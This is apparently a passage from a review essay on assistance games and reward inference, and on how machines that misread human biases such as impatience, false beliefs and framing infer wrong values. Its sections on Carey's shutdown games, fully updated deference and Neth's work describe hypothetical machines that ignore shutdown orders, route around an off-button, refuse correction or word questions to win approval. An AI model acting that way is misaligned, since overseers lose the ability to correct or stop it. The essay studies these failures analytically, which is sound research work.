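Garber and colleagues ask why anyone should mind a machine that bypasses people only when doing so maximises those people's payoff. One of their answers is that the payoff function may be only the one that best fits how a person acts, and may not capture everything she wants. Knowing b doesn't solve this problem, because b is measured in terms of that payoff function.

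## What happens if the machine takes a bias for a preference?

In one respect, a machine that doesn't know about a person's bias is safer than one that does. In the worked example, a machine that knows an over-cautious traveller's threshold is 1.5 calculates a Δ of −0.179 and books the flight without asking. If it wrongly thinks she is rational, it calculates a Δ of 0.198 and asks, so she keeps her veto, although she uses it badly. The machine chooses by its own estimate of Δ, so Theorem 1 makes it defer if it believes she is rational, even when she isn't.

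Building machines that assume everyone is rational works only in a single round. In a longer game, the machine mistakes a person's bias for a preference and includes it in its estimate of her reward function. This model of humans is misspecified, meaning that it leaves out the truth, so no amount of data can lead the machine to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left misspecification to future work, but warned that a machine too confident in its estimates would be difficult to correct.

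### Ninety-nine inflated reports

Suppose a machine is deciding whether to enrol a woman in an evening class. The class is worth −0.5 to her because such classes always leave her tired and bored, but she forgets this whenever the machine asks. Her reports of the class's value average +0.5, which is 1 too high, and vary randomly around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The machine's initial belief about the class's value has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It knows about the random error but assumes that her reports are right on average.

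Each report is as precise as the machine's starting belief, so the starting belief counts as one extra report of zero. After n reports that average 0.5, the machine's mean is 0.5n/(n + 1) and its variance is 1/(n + 1). The break-even noise level, σ²/(2|μ|), is therefore 1/n.

| Reports heard | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance the class is good for her, in the machine's view | Highest β at which the machine asks |
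|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | No limit |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 64% | 1 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 81% | 0.25 |
| 24 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 99% | 0.04 |
| 99 | 0.495 | 0.10 | Over 99.9999% | 0.01 |

After 99 reports, the true value lies about ten standard deviations below the machine's estimate. If the machine puts her noise level above about 0.01, it enrols her without asking. If her reports had been unbiased, its mean estimate after 99 of them would typically have been −0.495, and it would rightly have declined to act.

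A noise level of 0.01 is a very strict requirement for a person whose reports scatter by 1. If the machine assumes that her vetoes are as noisy as her reports, it asks after one typical report but stops after the second. Even if it assumes her vetoes are perfect, Δ after 99 reports is only about 7 billionths, which even a slight inconvenience of asking outweighs.

How much she loses by this depends on whether her vetoes share the bias of her reports. If they do, she would allow anything worth more than −1, including this class, so asking her would not have helped. But if she exaggerates its value only when it is months away and sees it clearly on the evening itself, she would have vetoed it, and she loses 0.5 because the machine did not ask.

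The machine can't detect the bias from the reports, because someone who overrates a class worth −0.5 by 1 produces the same average and scatter as an unbiased person describing a class worth +0.5. A thousand more reports would only make the machine more confident in the wrong value. A wrong noise level made the machine misjudge only the size of U, but this bias makes it misjudge the sign too.

### When a wrong model predicts well

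The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans made the general case in an essay on inverse reinforcement learning. The algorithms they discuss learn by predicting what people do, and nobody observes people's values directly. Suppose a woman walks to a café and finds it closed. If the algorithm assumes she knew the opening hours, it infers that she wanted a walk. Someone who keeps forgetting his passwords may appear to want to reset them.

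They also simulated a procrastinator. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. Their first algorithm assumes that she is rational apart from random noise. A rational person who cared about the paper would write it on the first day, so after six days of waiting the algorithm is very confident that finishing it isn't worth the effort to her. When she does the work, the algorithm's estimate returns to roughly where it began, because it now attributes all her behaviour to noise. A second algorithm, which allows that she may be impatient, never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

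In Alice's case, the data contradicted the wrong model only on the last day. By then, a helper acting on the day-six estimate might already have taken the paper off her list.

The mistake can stay hidden for a long time. Suppose a man does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. An algorithm that models him as enjoying boring tasks predicts him correctly 99 per cent of the time. An algorithm that models his plan but gets a few details wrong could easily do worse. A designer who compared the two on accuracy would then pick the wrong one. The first algorithm's error shows up when circumstances change. For example, if a shortcut to the goal appears, it wrongly predicts that he will ignore it.

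Some biases would still look like preferences even if the person's circumstances changed. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a treatment existed that always worked, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that Bob values smoking would predict his behavior correctly with or without the treatment. People reject that theory because of what they know about addiction, and Steinhardt and Evans doubt that this knowledge can easily be turned into a formal assumption. Asking Bob's permission before buying him cigarettes wouldn't reveal the mistake either, since he would presumably say yes.

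### A sign error and a shutdown button

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studied what a misspecified machine does when told to shut down. His simplest game has no shutdown button. The machine chooses between a safe option worth 1 to the person and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is hidden from the machine and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky option is therefore worth either 2 or −50. The person knows θ and gives the machine an order, which it may follow or not.

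The machine has the right formula in 90 per cent of games. In the other 10 per cent, a programming error has turned the minus sign into a plus, so the machine values the risky option at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the faulty machine takes the risky option whatever she orders. In 5 per cent of games the machine is faulty and θ is 1, and she loses 50, which lowers her average by 2.5. She gains at most 2 in any game, so her average is negative however well she plays.

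Carey then gives her a button to press once the machine has started on the risky option. Shutting down is worth 0, but the faulty machine calculates that carrying on is worth 2 or 54, so by its estimates shutting down is wrong for every value of θ. It assumes that people make random mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time, and it can only interpret her order to stop as one of them. It therefore carries on, and the average stays negative.

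The button does work if the programmers hard-wire the machine to obey it. She can then order the safe option every time. A working machine obeys, for a payoff of 1. A faulty one tries to take the risky option anyway, so she knows it is faulty and shuts it down, for a payoff of 0. Her expected payoff is then 0.9.

This solution fails if the machine can take a detour on which the button doesn't work. The faulty machine knows that she might press the button and that it would obey, so it takes the detour, and the loss of 50 returns. Carey tries giving the machine a large reward for shutting down, but then a working machine shuts down too, and the game is worth nothing. He also tries a proposal by Armstrong (2010), which is to give the machine exactly the reward it expected from carrying on. That works if the detour slightly reduces the machine's reward. If the detour slightly increases it, perhaps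 because the machine can put the button's hardware to another use, the machine takes the detour.

### From wrong rewards to wrong beliefs about people

In Carey's games, the machine's reward formula is wrong and the person makes almost no mistakes. Carey says that an incorrect prior (the machine's starting belief) would cause the same trouble after a trivial change to the games. *The Veto Variable* goes further and takes his result to cover a machine with a wrong prior about how rational the person is.

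In a single round, a machine that wrongly thinks the human is rational defers to her, as the traveller's machine did. Trouble arises when the machine thinks she is more cautious or more erratic than she is. Suppose she is rational but the machine thinks she refuses every trip worth less than 1.5. It then estimates Δ at −0.179 and books without asking, although her veto was actually worth 0.198. This can happen even if its belief about the trip is accurate, because the only error is in its model of her.

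Over many rounds, a wrong belief that she is unbiased can also do the damage, through what the machine learns. The faulty machine in Carey's games gives zero probability to shutting down being right, while the machine in the evening class example gives it a probability of about 4 in 10 million. The difference matters little in practice, because the machine will enrol her unless it thinks her vetoes are almost perfect.

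Leaving out part of what the person cares about has a similar effect. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot acting on its estimate of her reward function never follows an order that would be wrong under every reward function it considers possible. In their simulations, robots that tracked fewer features of each option than she cared about were less obedient than they should have been, and sometimes did worse for her than a robot that followed every order. Robots that tracked irrelevant extra features were more obedient than necessary, but eventually did better than the robot that followed every order.

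Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot should first check its model against a batch of a person's orders. Carey replies with an example of a robot that can't tell two actions apart, one good and one bad. The person always chooses the good one, but the robot sees only that she chose "the action". It predicts this perfectly, so it passes the check, and from then on it always performs the bad one. If the good action is to shut down, the robot ignores every order to do so. The machine in the evening class example would also pass this kind of check, since it predicts the biased person's reports as well as anyone could.

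### Explaining an objection away

If the machine has misjudged a person, whether she can correct it by objecting again depends on the kind of error it attributes to her.

Suppose a machine puts the probability that a man's favourite ice cream is vanilla at 99 per cent, and he asks for chocolate. A machine that took people at their word would conclude that he prefers chocolate. One that accounts for human biases could instead attribute the request to embarrassment about his plain tastes. If it assumes that 95 per cent of chocolate lovers and 20 per cent of vanilla lovers ask for chocolate, his request lowers the probability of vanilla from 99 to 95 per cent.

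If the machine thinks that vanilla lovers ask for chocolate by random mistake, a user's second request for chocolate lowers its confidence that he prefers vanilla to 81 per cent. His third lowers it to 48 per cent, and the machine gives him chocolate. But if it thinks that one vanilla lover in five is embarrassed and always asks for chocolate, it learns nothing from the second request. It remains 95 per cent sure that he prefers vanilla and keeps serving it, however often he asks for chocolate.

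Adding systematic biases to the machine's model of humans does not necessarily make the machine easier to correct. The model has to include people who love vanilla but are embarrassed to admit it, because they exist, but including them also gives the machine a reason to discount everything the man says. Only a different kind of evidence, such as which tub he finishes when nobody is looking, would change its estimate of what he prefers.

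### A small chance of a misleading answer

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a little distrust can be enough to end deference. An assistant is considering booking a hotel for its owner, Alice, and thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. If there is a chance ε that her answer is wrong, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. Her answer might be wrong because the assistant misheard her, or because she is lying or deceiving herself.

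Mathematically, this is the fixed error rate from the discussion of random mistakes. Neth's new point concerns the assistant's starting belief. In Russell's version of the hotel example, the assistant believes the booking's value to Alice lies between −40 and 60. With an error rate of ε, booking is worth 10 and asking is worth 18 − 26ε, so the assistant goes on asking until ε reaches 31 per cent. Alice is equally reliable in both cases, and only the assistant's starting belief differs.

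The off-switch game was originally attractive because the machine would defer to people even if designers hadn't written down the right reward function. Neth replies that writing down the right starting belief is presumably just as hard, and that deference depends on that belief when people's signals can mislead. The evening class example adds a further difficulty, because the machine started with a reasonable belief and acquired an unreasonable one by listening to her.

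Neth also considers building machines that ignore the possibility of misleading answers. He thinks that this might not be feasible, and that such a machine would be much worse at tasks that require an accurate picture of human psychology, such as playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. People would be unlikely to rely on the machine for anything critical.

Neth argues that a machine which defers nearly all the time is not good enough, partly because a single failure could be irreversible. He borrows a case from Russell in which a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident that people would approve but slightly doubts that their answer would be reliable, it goes ahead without asking.

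Some machines might even have reason to refuse the person's answer. The rule that free information never hurts applies to a chooser that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst case can have reason to refuse evidence, since evidence is sometimes misleading. So can a machine that assigns some probability to updating incorrectly, and Neth expects advanced machines to do this because exact updating is often computationally infeasible. This problem would arise even if the person were perfectly rational, so it isn't specific to human bias.

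### Fully updated deference

In the evening class example, the machine stops asking once it has learned enough to be confident. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing critic of assistance games, argues that a capable machine would foresee this and resist shutdown before then. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical machine with three equally likely theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer tries to switch it off, so it concludes that people want either red paperclips or yellow staples. If it picks one, it has a 50 per cent chance of being right, and if it makes half of each, it is sure to get half the value. Letting the programmer switch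 it off is better than either, as long as people left to themselves would achieve more than half of what the machine could achieve if it knew the answer. With a million theories left instead of two, shutdown would be the best choice even if people could achieve very little by themselves.

But the machine can also refuse to shut down, find out whether people want red paperclips or yellow staples, and then make them. By the machine's own estimate, this is better than every other option. People get what they want if one of the theories is true, but if they want neither, the machine still fills the world with paperclips or staples, and it never has a reason to let them stop it.

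Russell replied that a well-designed machine starts with a weak belief and converges gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission along the way. In his view, it could become certain of something badly wrong only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero. He added that a slightly wrong reward function would be tolerable, because people who got 99.9 per cent of the value of the right one would probably still be much better off than without the machine.

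Yudkowsky answered that the machine stops looking for evidence when more evidence is no longer worth the effort, even if it is still uncertain. He expects its average estimate at that point to be far from what people value, under any learning rule that anyone knows how to write down. Astral Codex Ten didn't take a side, and described the disagreement as being about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

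The evening class example suggests that it could. The machine's starting belief gave some probability to every possible value of the class, as Russell asks, but the machine still became almost certain of the wrong value because it had ruled out the possibility that her reports were biased. Russell could reply that designers should allow for bias too, and a machine that allowed for a bias of unknown size would stay unsure after any number of reports. His condition would then have to cover every way people might misjudge or misreport what they want, which is much more than a list of things they might value.

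Russell and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much a designer gains by having the machine learn values. Astral Codex Ten had objected that someone still has to write the rules for inferring preferences from behaviour, and get them right the first time. Russell compared this to complaining that an algorithm for square roots is no better than guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky accepted that a correct learning rule is almost certainly much simpler than human preferences. But he worried that if the rule had a mistake in it, the machine would learn the wrong values and would not let anyone switch it off to correct the rule.

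## Which way do impatience, false beliefs and framing push the inferred reward?

In the evening class example, the machine became so sure of a wrong value because the woman overrated the class by the same amount on average, however often it asked. Real biases are often less regular. Impatience, false beliefs and sensitivity to wording all cause predictable errors, but the direction of the error can change with when a person decides, which facts they have wrong, or who writes the question.

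### Impatience from afar and at the door

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people discount the future exponentially, so that a reward loses a fixed fraction of its value for each unit of delay. Delay then shrinks all rewards in the same proportion, so a person who prefers one option to another today will still prefer it tomorrow. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, point out that only exponential discounting keeps preferences consistent in this way, and that hyperbolic discounting seems to fit people better. In the simplest form of hyperbolic discounting, a reward at delay d counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value.

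Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of a hyperbolic discounter who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to her today. She also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, since these are worth $3.44 and $3.23 to her today. When the 30th day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

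The same thing can happen on a walk to dinner. Suppose a woman values a donut at 10 and a vegetarian meal at 15, and the vegetarian cafe is two steps further along the street than the donut shop.

| Steps to the donut shop | Donut's discounted value | Meal's discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2.14 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 |

A person sets out for a cafe and ends up eating a donut. The donut is worth 5 less to her than the cafe meal, but at the door of the donut shop she chooses as a rational person would if it were worth 5 more. A machine that sees only her choices at the door and assumes she is noisily rational infers that she prefers donuts.

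We can also write her impatience as a threshold b, like the one for the over-cautious traveller. If the machine offers to take her to the cafe when the donut shop is d steps away, she agrees only if the meal is worth more than 10 + 20/(1 + d). So b = 20/(1 + d), which is 20 at the door, 4 at four steps and 1 at nineteen steps. It shrinks with distance but stays positive, because she always demands too much of the option that comes later.

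Whether she looks cautious or permissive depends on what the machine proposes. If it offers her a donut on her way to the cafe, she is too willing to accept by the same amount, 20/(1 + d). A machine that knew her threshold and expected its proposals to be good would always ask her about the donut, but might take her to the cafe without asking. It could also ask her earlier, when her answer would be less distorted.

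This assumes the undiscounted values, 10 and 15, are what she really wants. Evans and colleagues make the same assumption, and it fits people who regret giving in to temptation. Someone who thinks her wishes at the door are just as much her own would say the machine has made no mistake.

### People who see it coming

Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of impatient planner. A naive planner assumes that she will weigh her options later as she does now, and a sophisticated planner correctly predicts that she won't. They place both on a small map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. The naive planner takes the shortest route to the cafe, passes a donut store and goes in. A simple liking for donuts can't explain this, because the other branch was closer to where she started. The sophisticated planner takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the temptation.

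Given a person's path, their program considers many combinations of values, beliefs, discount rate, noise level and type of planner, and weights each one by how probable it makes that path. From the naive planner's path, it infers that she is either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, but not by enough to walk past the donut shop. In the example above, a naive planner who starts four steps from the donut shop and gives in at the door must value the meal at between 14 and 30.

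The program then received data on three episodes in which the same person chose donuts twice and the cafe once. It gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the cafe. A version that didn't model time inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts and had to treat her visit to the cafe as noise. But 0.59 isn't much more than an even chance, and it depends on the program's starting assumptions. It rises when the starting probability of high noise is lower.

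Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 people who had already seen evidence that the walker liked the cafe rated explanations for the two paths. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation and to avoiding it. In another, 50 people saw the same three episodes as the program, and 54 per cent inferred that the walker preferred the cafe. The reported margin of 7 points includes an even split, so the result shows at most that people don't simply count choices. Agreement with human judges is also an imperfect test of whether an inference is right, and Evans and colleagues call for better tests.

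Foresight matters because a machine can draw different conclusions about people with the same values and impatience. In Skalse and Abate's example, a gym membership has a payoff of −1 when bought, −16 for the exercise at the next step, and 30 for the benefits one step later. Discounted from the start, the plan looks worthwhile at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she would rather go home. A naive planner joins and never exercises. A sophisticated planner doesn't join, because she knows she would waste the fee. A third type, which Skalse and Abate call resolute, joins and exercises as planned.

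All three people value the benefits at 30. A machine that ignored discounting would correctly infer from the resolute planner that the benefits were worth more than 17. It would infer from the sophisticated planner that they were worth less than 17, and from the naive planner that they were worth less than 16. It would treat the naive planner's purchase of the membership as an error.

Knowing exactly how a person discounts does not fully solve the problem. Suppose that the membership were free, exercising had a payoff of −10 and the benefits were worth 18. A naive planner would calculate the same values as before, 1 for joining and −1 for exercising, so she would behave the same way. Yet the plan's undiscounted value is 8 here, compared with 13 before. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that even unlimited observation of a hyperbolic discounter usually doesn't determine her rewards precisely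 enough to work out what a consistent planner with those rewards would do.

### False beliefs about how things work

Evans and colleagues also used a version of the map in which the noodle shop is closed. A walker takes the long way round and ends up at the vegetarian cafe. If she knew the noodle shop was closed, the program can't infer from her route how much she likes noodles. If she thought it was open, the best explanation is that she likes noodles a great deal and settled for the cafe. Some of the 40 people who wrote explanations for this route said she wanted noodles and thought the shop was open. The three most plausible kinds of explanation were the same for the people and the program, and false beliefs ranked above temptation in both.

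In Steinhardt and Evans's example, a woman goes to a café without knowing it is closed, and a machine that assumed she knew would miss what she wanted. It would also miss her liking for noodles if she never went to an open noodle shop because she wrongly believed it was closed. But false beliefs can also make the machine overestimate how much somebody likes something. A man who keeps ordering a dish because he thinks it is healthy may seem to love the taste.

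Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, study false beliefs about what one's own actions do. Their method assumes that a person acts almost optimally given what she believes her actions do. It first finds the beliefs that make her actions most probable in tasks whose goals are known, then uses those beliefs to infer what she wants in new tasks. Several known tasks are necessary because a belief that every action leads straight to the goal could explain any behaviour in a single task.

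They tested the method on a simulated user moving around a grid of 49 squares with four buttons. She had the buttons mixed up, so she might press "left" and move down. A standard algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that she knew what the buttons did, failed to learn her goals. It learned them accurately once it was given the new method's estimate of her beliefs about the buttons. Her errors are systematic, but they don't favour any particular square. When she wants to go left, she appears to want to go down, and with a different goal she would appear to want something else.

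Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags, for 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without. Without assistance they often crashed, and Reddy and colleagues say they played as if they underestimated gravity. By the method's estimate, their actions made more sense for a game running more slowly than the real one. The assistance worked out where a player expected each action to take the craft and chose the action that would actually take it there.

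With assistance, the players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less often (p < 0.0001 for both). They made 84 actions a minute instead of 18. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

The study shows that a model of people's beliefs can be useful, but it is weaker evidence that the players believed the game was slower. The assistance cut the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which might help any player, and a player who understood the physics but reacted slowly could crash in the same way. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know how the world works but plan with a simplified model because planning with the real one is too difficult. The players' goal was known in advance, so only the simulation tested whether the method improves reward inference.

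The direction of a player's error depends on whether the game runs faster or slower than she expects. If she expects a slow game and gets a fast one, she brakes too late. If the game were even slower than she expected, she would presumably brake too early. Experience can also correct a false belief. Someone who finds the noodle shop closed will know that next time, whereas knowing about one's impatience doesn't remove it.

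### Whoever words the question

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. A group of 152 students read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72 per cent chose the first programme. Another 155 students read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the first programme.

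Tversky and Kahneman explain this by the starting point each wording suggests. "Saved" suggests counting the lives as gains, and people tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble. "Die" suggests counting the deaths as losses, and people tend to gamble to avoid a sure loss.

Suppose a machine treated each group's answers as repeated choices by one noisily rational person. From the first group's answers, it would infer that the certain programme was better by 0.94β, where β is the noise level, and from the second's, that the gamble was better by 1.27β. If it pooled all 307 answers, 47 per cent would favour the certain programme, and it would infer that the two were about equally good. This pooled estimate depends on how many people read each version.

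*A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* describes the framing effect as a reliable finding reported in hundreds of papers. *Online panels in social science research* found it in every online sample tested. In its sample from the crowdworking site Mechanical Turk, 73.7 per cent chose the certain option under the positive wording and 41.0 per cent under the negative one.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the exact wording. The original problem describes the certain programme only by the 200 saved or only by the 400 dead. Some readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and for them preferring that programme is not a mistake. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) tested many combinations of wording on 1,697 American adults, who each answered four questions about a disease, a drought,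 an investment and a wildfire. With the original style of wording, 23.8 per cent chose the gamble when the question was about gains and 47.5 per cent when it was about losses. The difference is clear but less than half the size of the one in 1981, and most people chose the certain option under both wordings.

The table gives the percentage who chose the gamble under some of the other wordings.

| What the question mentions | Worded as gains | Worded as losses |
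|---|---|---|
| Both sides of both options | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| Only the good side of the certain option and the bad side of the gamble | 11.3% | 20.7% |
| Only the bad side of the certain option and the good side of the gamble | 62.0% | 82.3% |

The first row shows that some framing effect remains when nothing is left out, so the "at least 200" reading can't be the whole explanation. But changing what is left out moves the answers by 50 to 60 percentage points, far more than switching between gains and losses does.

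Someone with an interest in a person's answer can use framing to influence it. Tversky and Kahneman mention credit-card industry representatives who asked that the price difference between cash and card be called a cash discount rather than a credit-card surcharge. In an assistance game, the machine proposes the action, so it may also choose how the question is worded.

If the machine knows how wording affects her, the off-switch game gives it a reason to choose a fair wording. In the worked example, three wordings that give her thresholds of −1, 0 and 1 produce a Δ of 0.096, 0.198 and 0.006 respectively. The machine does best with the neutral wording, where the threshold is 0, because her answer is then most informative. But this incentive shrinks as the machine becomes more confident, and a machine that believes she is rational sees no difference between the wordings. If its training had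 rewarded it for getting approval, it might well settle on the wording that gets the most approval.

Some evidence suggests that wording also affects the ratings developers use to train AI systems through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) asked 15 people to rate how harmful some prompts were on a scale of 1 to 100. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning moved the average rating by 17.7 points. This result came from only two pairs of prompts, and the change was statistically significant in only one. Only about 13 per cent of participants in the survey shifted by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with so large an average.

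Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, deliberately used presentation to influence people's choices. They taught participants the scoring rules of a delivery game, in which each move loses a point, a coin earns one and reaching the destination earns 50, then asked them to compare pairs of short drives. A drive that collects coins can score more points so far than one that heads straight for the destination, so it isn't obvious which to prefer. Some participants saw the points each drive had earned, others saw how far each drive fell short of the best possible play, and a control group saw neither. Participants who saw a number made choices that matched it more closely than the control group's choices did, although everyone had learned the same scoring rules.

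The learning algorithm also recovered a good reward function more often when people's answers fitted the model it assumed. So instead of modelling a bias, designers can change the question until people answer the way the algorithm assumes. But changing only the question had a significant effect in some settings and not others. Training people to judge drives by their distance from the best play didn't carry over to a second game, possibly because the training tired them out.

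### Does the error keep one direction?

Each of these biases pushes people the same way as long as the situation stays the same, but the direction can reverse when the situation changes. A hyperbolic discounter who always decides at the door of the donut shop always chooses the donut. If the cafe came first and the donut shop two steps later, she would be just as impatient, but at the cafe door she would compare 15 for the meal with 3.33 for the donut. A noisily rational model would then overestimate her preference for the meal instead of inferring that she prefers the donut.

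A systematic bias can look like noise across a varied set of situations. If a machine sees equal numbers of questions worded as gains and as losses, some of the errors cancel. This balance is not guaranteed in practice, because shops that sell tempting things want to be where people will pass them, and advertisers choose their own words.

A machine with a good enough model of people can learn from a choice that reverses. Suppose instead that the machine watches the woman choose between the donut and the meal 20 times, and she decides at the door and chooses the donut every time. A model in which she prefers donuts and slips 5 per cent of the time fits these choices well. A model in which she prefers the meal but is impatient, with the same rate of slips, fits them equally well, so the machine can't distinguish between the two.

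Suppose she makes ten of the choices at the door and ten on the day before, always choosing the donut at the door and the meal on the day before. The impatient model still gives the whole sequence a probability of about 0.36. A model with a fixed preference and random errors can at best give each choice a probability of one half, and the sequence about one in a million. Even if the machine had started with a probability of only one in 1,000 for impatience, that probability would now be 99.7 per cent. A dislike of walking wouldn't explain the pattern, because the cafe is two steps further away whether she decides at the door or on the day before.

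Similarly, Tversky and Kahneman compare changes in wording to changes in viewpoint. If two mountains seem to change in relative height as a traveller moves, she knows that some of her impressions must be wrong, even if she never learns the true heights. Tversky and Kahneman also note that in the disease problem, it isn't obvious which of the two preferences people should give up. The machine can learn from a reversal that wording affects a person's choice, but not whether she would rather save 200 people for certain or take the gamble. With impatience, it is easier to tell which preference to keep, if one accepts that the choice she makes well in advance is closer to what she wants. More generally, behaviour alone may not be enough to separate a person's biases from her values.

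The reversal is useful only if the machine's human model includes the bias. With a noisily rational model, the machine can explain inconsistent choices only by inferring that her values are closer together or her noise level is higher. In the example, it would conclude that she doesn't care what she eats. If other evidence showed that she did care, it would conclude that she chooses almost at random. A machine that attributes her reversals to noise has less reason to defer to her, so it would discount her judgement because of errors it could have predicted.

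The machine also has to observe choices in different situations, and it may control which situations it observes. If it always asks at the same moment, with the same wording, it will never observe a reversal. Once it is confident, it has little reason to vary its questions. Designers who want it to detect such biases may therefore have to make it ask at different times and in different words, even when it expects the same answer.

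## How far off is the inferred reward when the model of the person is wrong?

People err in many ways besides impatience, false beliefs and framing, and nobody has a complete list. A machine that learns from people will therefore always use a human model that is wrong somewhere. That would be tolerable if small errors in the model caused only small errors in the inferred reward function, because each advance in psychology would then make the machine more reliable. But improving the model guarantees very little if a small error can make the inferred reward function completely wrong.

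Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) conclude in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that the inferred reward improves as the model of the person gets closer to the truth. But Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward.

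### Biases as changes to a planning rule

To compare many biases on equal terms, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, wrote each one as a change to a single rule. The rule is the Bellman update, the standard way to calculate how good a situation is when actions have delayed and uncertain results:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) is the value of situation s. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to situation s′, r is the reward for that step, and γ is the discount, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The sum averages over the possible results of an action, and the maximum picks the best action. A planner starts with rough guesses for V, applies the rule to every situation repeatedly, and stops when the values barely change. Each part of the rule can go wrong in a different way.

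| Bias | Change to the rule |
|---|---|
| Noise | Chooses better actions more often instead of always choosing the best |
| Illusion of control | Raises each probability to a power n and rescales, so that likely results look almost certain |
| Optimism or pessimism | Gives extra weight to good results, or to bad ones |
| Loss aversion | Compresses large rewards and multiplies losses by a constant |
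| Attention to peaks | Replaces the sum of the rewards with the largest single reward |
| Short-sightedness | Lowers γ, or looks only a few steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Replaces the constant discount with one that is steep at first and then flattens |

Suppose a walker can stay in a shelter worth 5 to her or cross an icy ridge to a hut worth 10. On the ridge she has a 70 per cent chance of reaching the hut and a 30 per cent chance of a fall worth −10. The ridge is worth 4 on average, so she ought to stay. If she has an illusion of control with n = 2, she acts as if the chances were 84 and 16 per cent, values the ridge at 6.9 and sets out. A machine that assumes she knows the odds infers that the hut is worth more than 11.4 to her.

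Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check an inference against it. They generated 20 random worlds, each with ten situations and two actions. Three of the situations had an unknown reward with four possible values, giving 64 candidate reward functions. The machine watched up to 30 steps and updated its beliefs by exact calculation, so approximation could not have caused its mistakes.

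The score was the log of the probability the machine gave to the true candidate. If all 64 candidates start equally likely, a machine that learns nothing leaves the true one at 1 in 64. When the person was biased and the machine treated her as noisily rational, it could do worse than this, because the evidence moved its belief towards the wrong candidates. In one example, a person who looks only four steps ahead can't see a reward further away and takes a nearby one instead. A machine that treats her as noisily rational infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

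The machine did not need a perfect model to avoid this. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength worked much better than assuming the person was noisily rational. The machine also did better when it confused two forms of short-sightedness, discounting future rewards heavily (a low γ) and planning only a limited number of steps ahead. A designer who knows that people are short-sighted may therefore not need to know the exact form or degree of their short-sightedness.

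Chan and colleagues also found that a machine can learn more from a biased person than from a rational one, provided it knows her bias exactly. In the random worlds, every bias except loss aversion had this effect at some strength. They repeated the test with a simulated driver who had one of four possible sets of preferences. If she planned seven steps ahead, she merged between two other cars whatever her preferences were. If she planned only three or five steps ahead and cared enough about speed, she overtook by going off the road. After watching her plan seven steps ahead, the machine typically still gave her true preferences their starting probability of 25 per cent. That probability typically rose to 44 per cent when she planned five steps ahead and 50 per cent when she planned three.

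Noise can help in the same way, as it did when a machine could learn the size of U from a noisy person's vetoes but only its sign from a rational person's. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. But they acknowledge that a machine needs a precise model of the bias to benefit, and all their results come from simulations.

### A bound on the error

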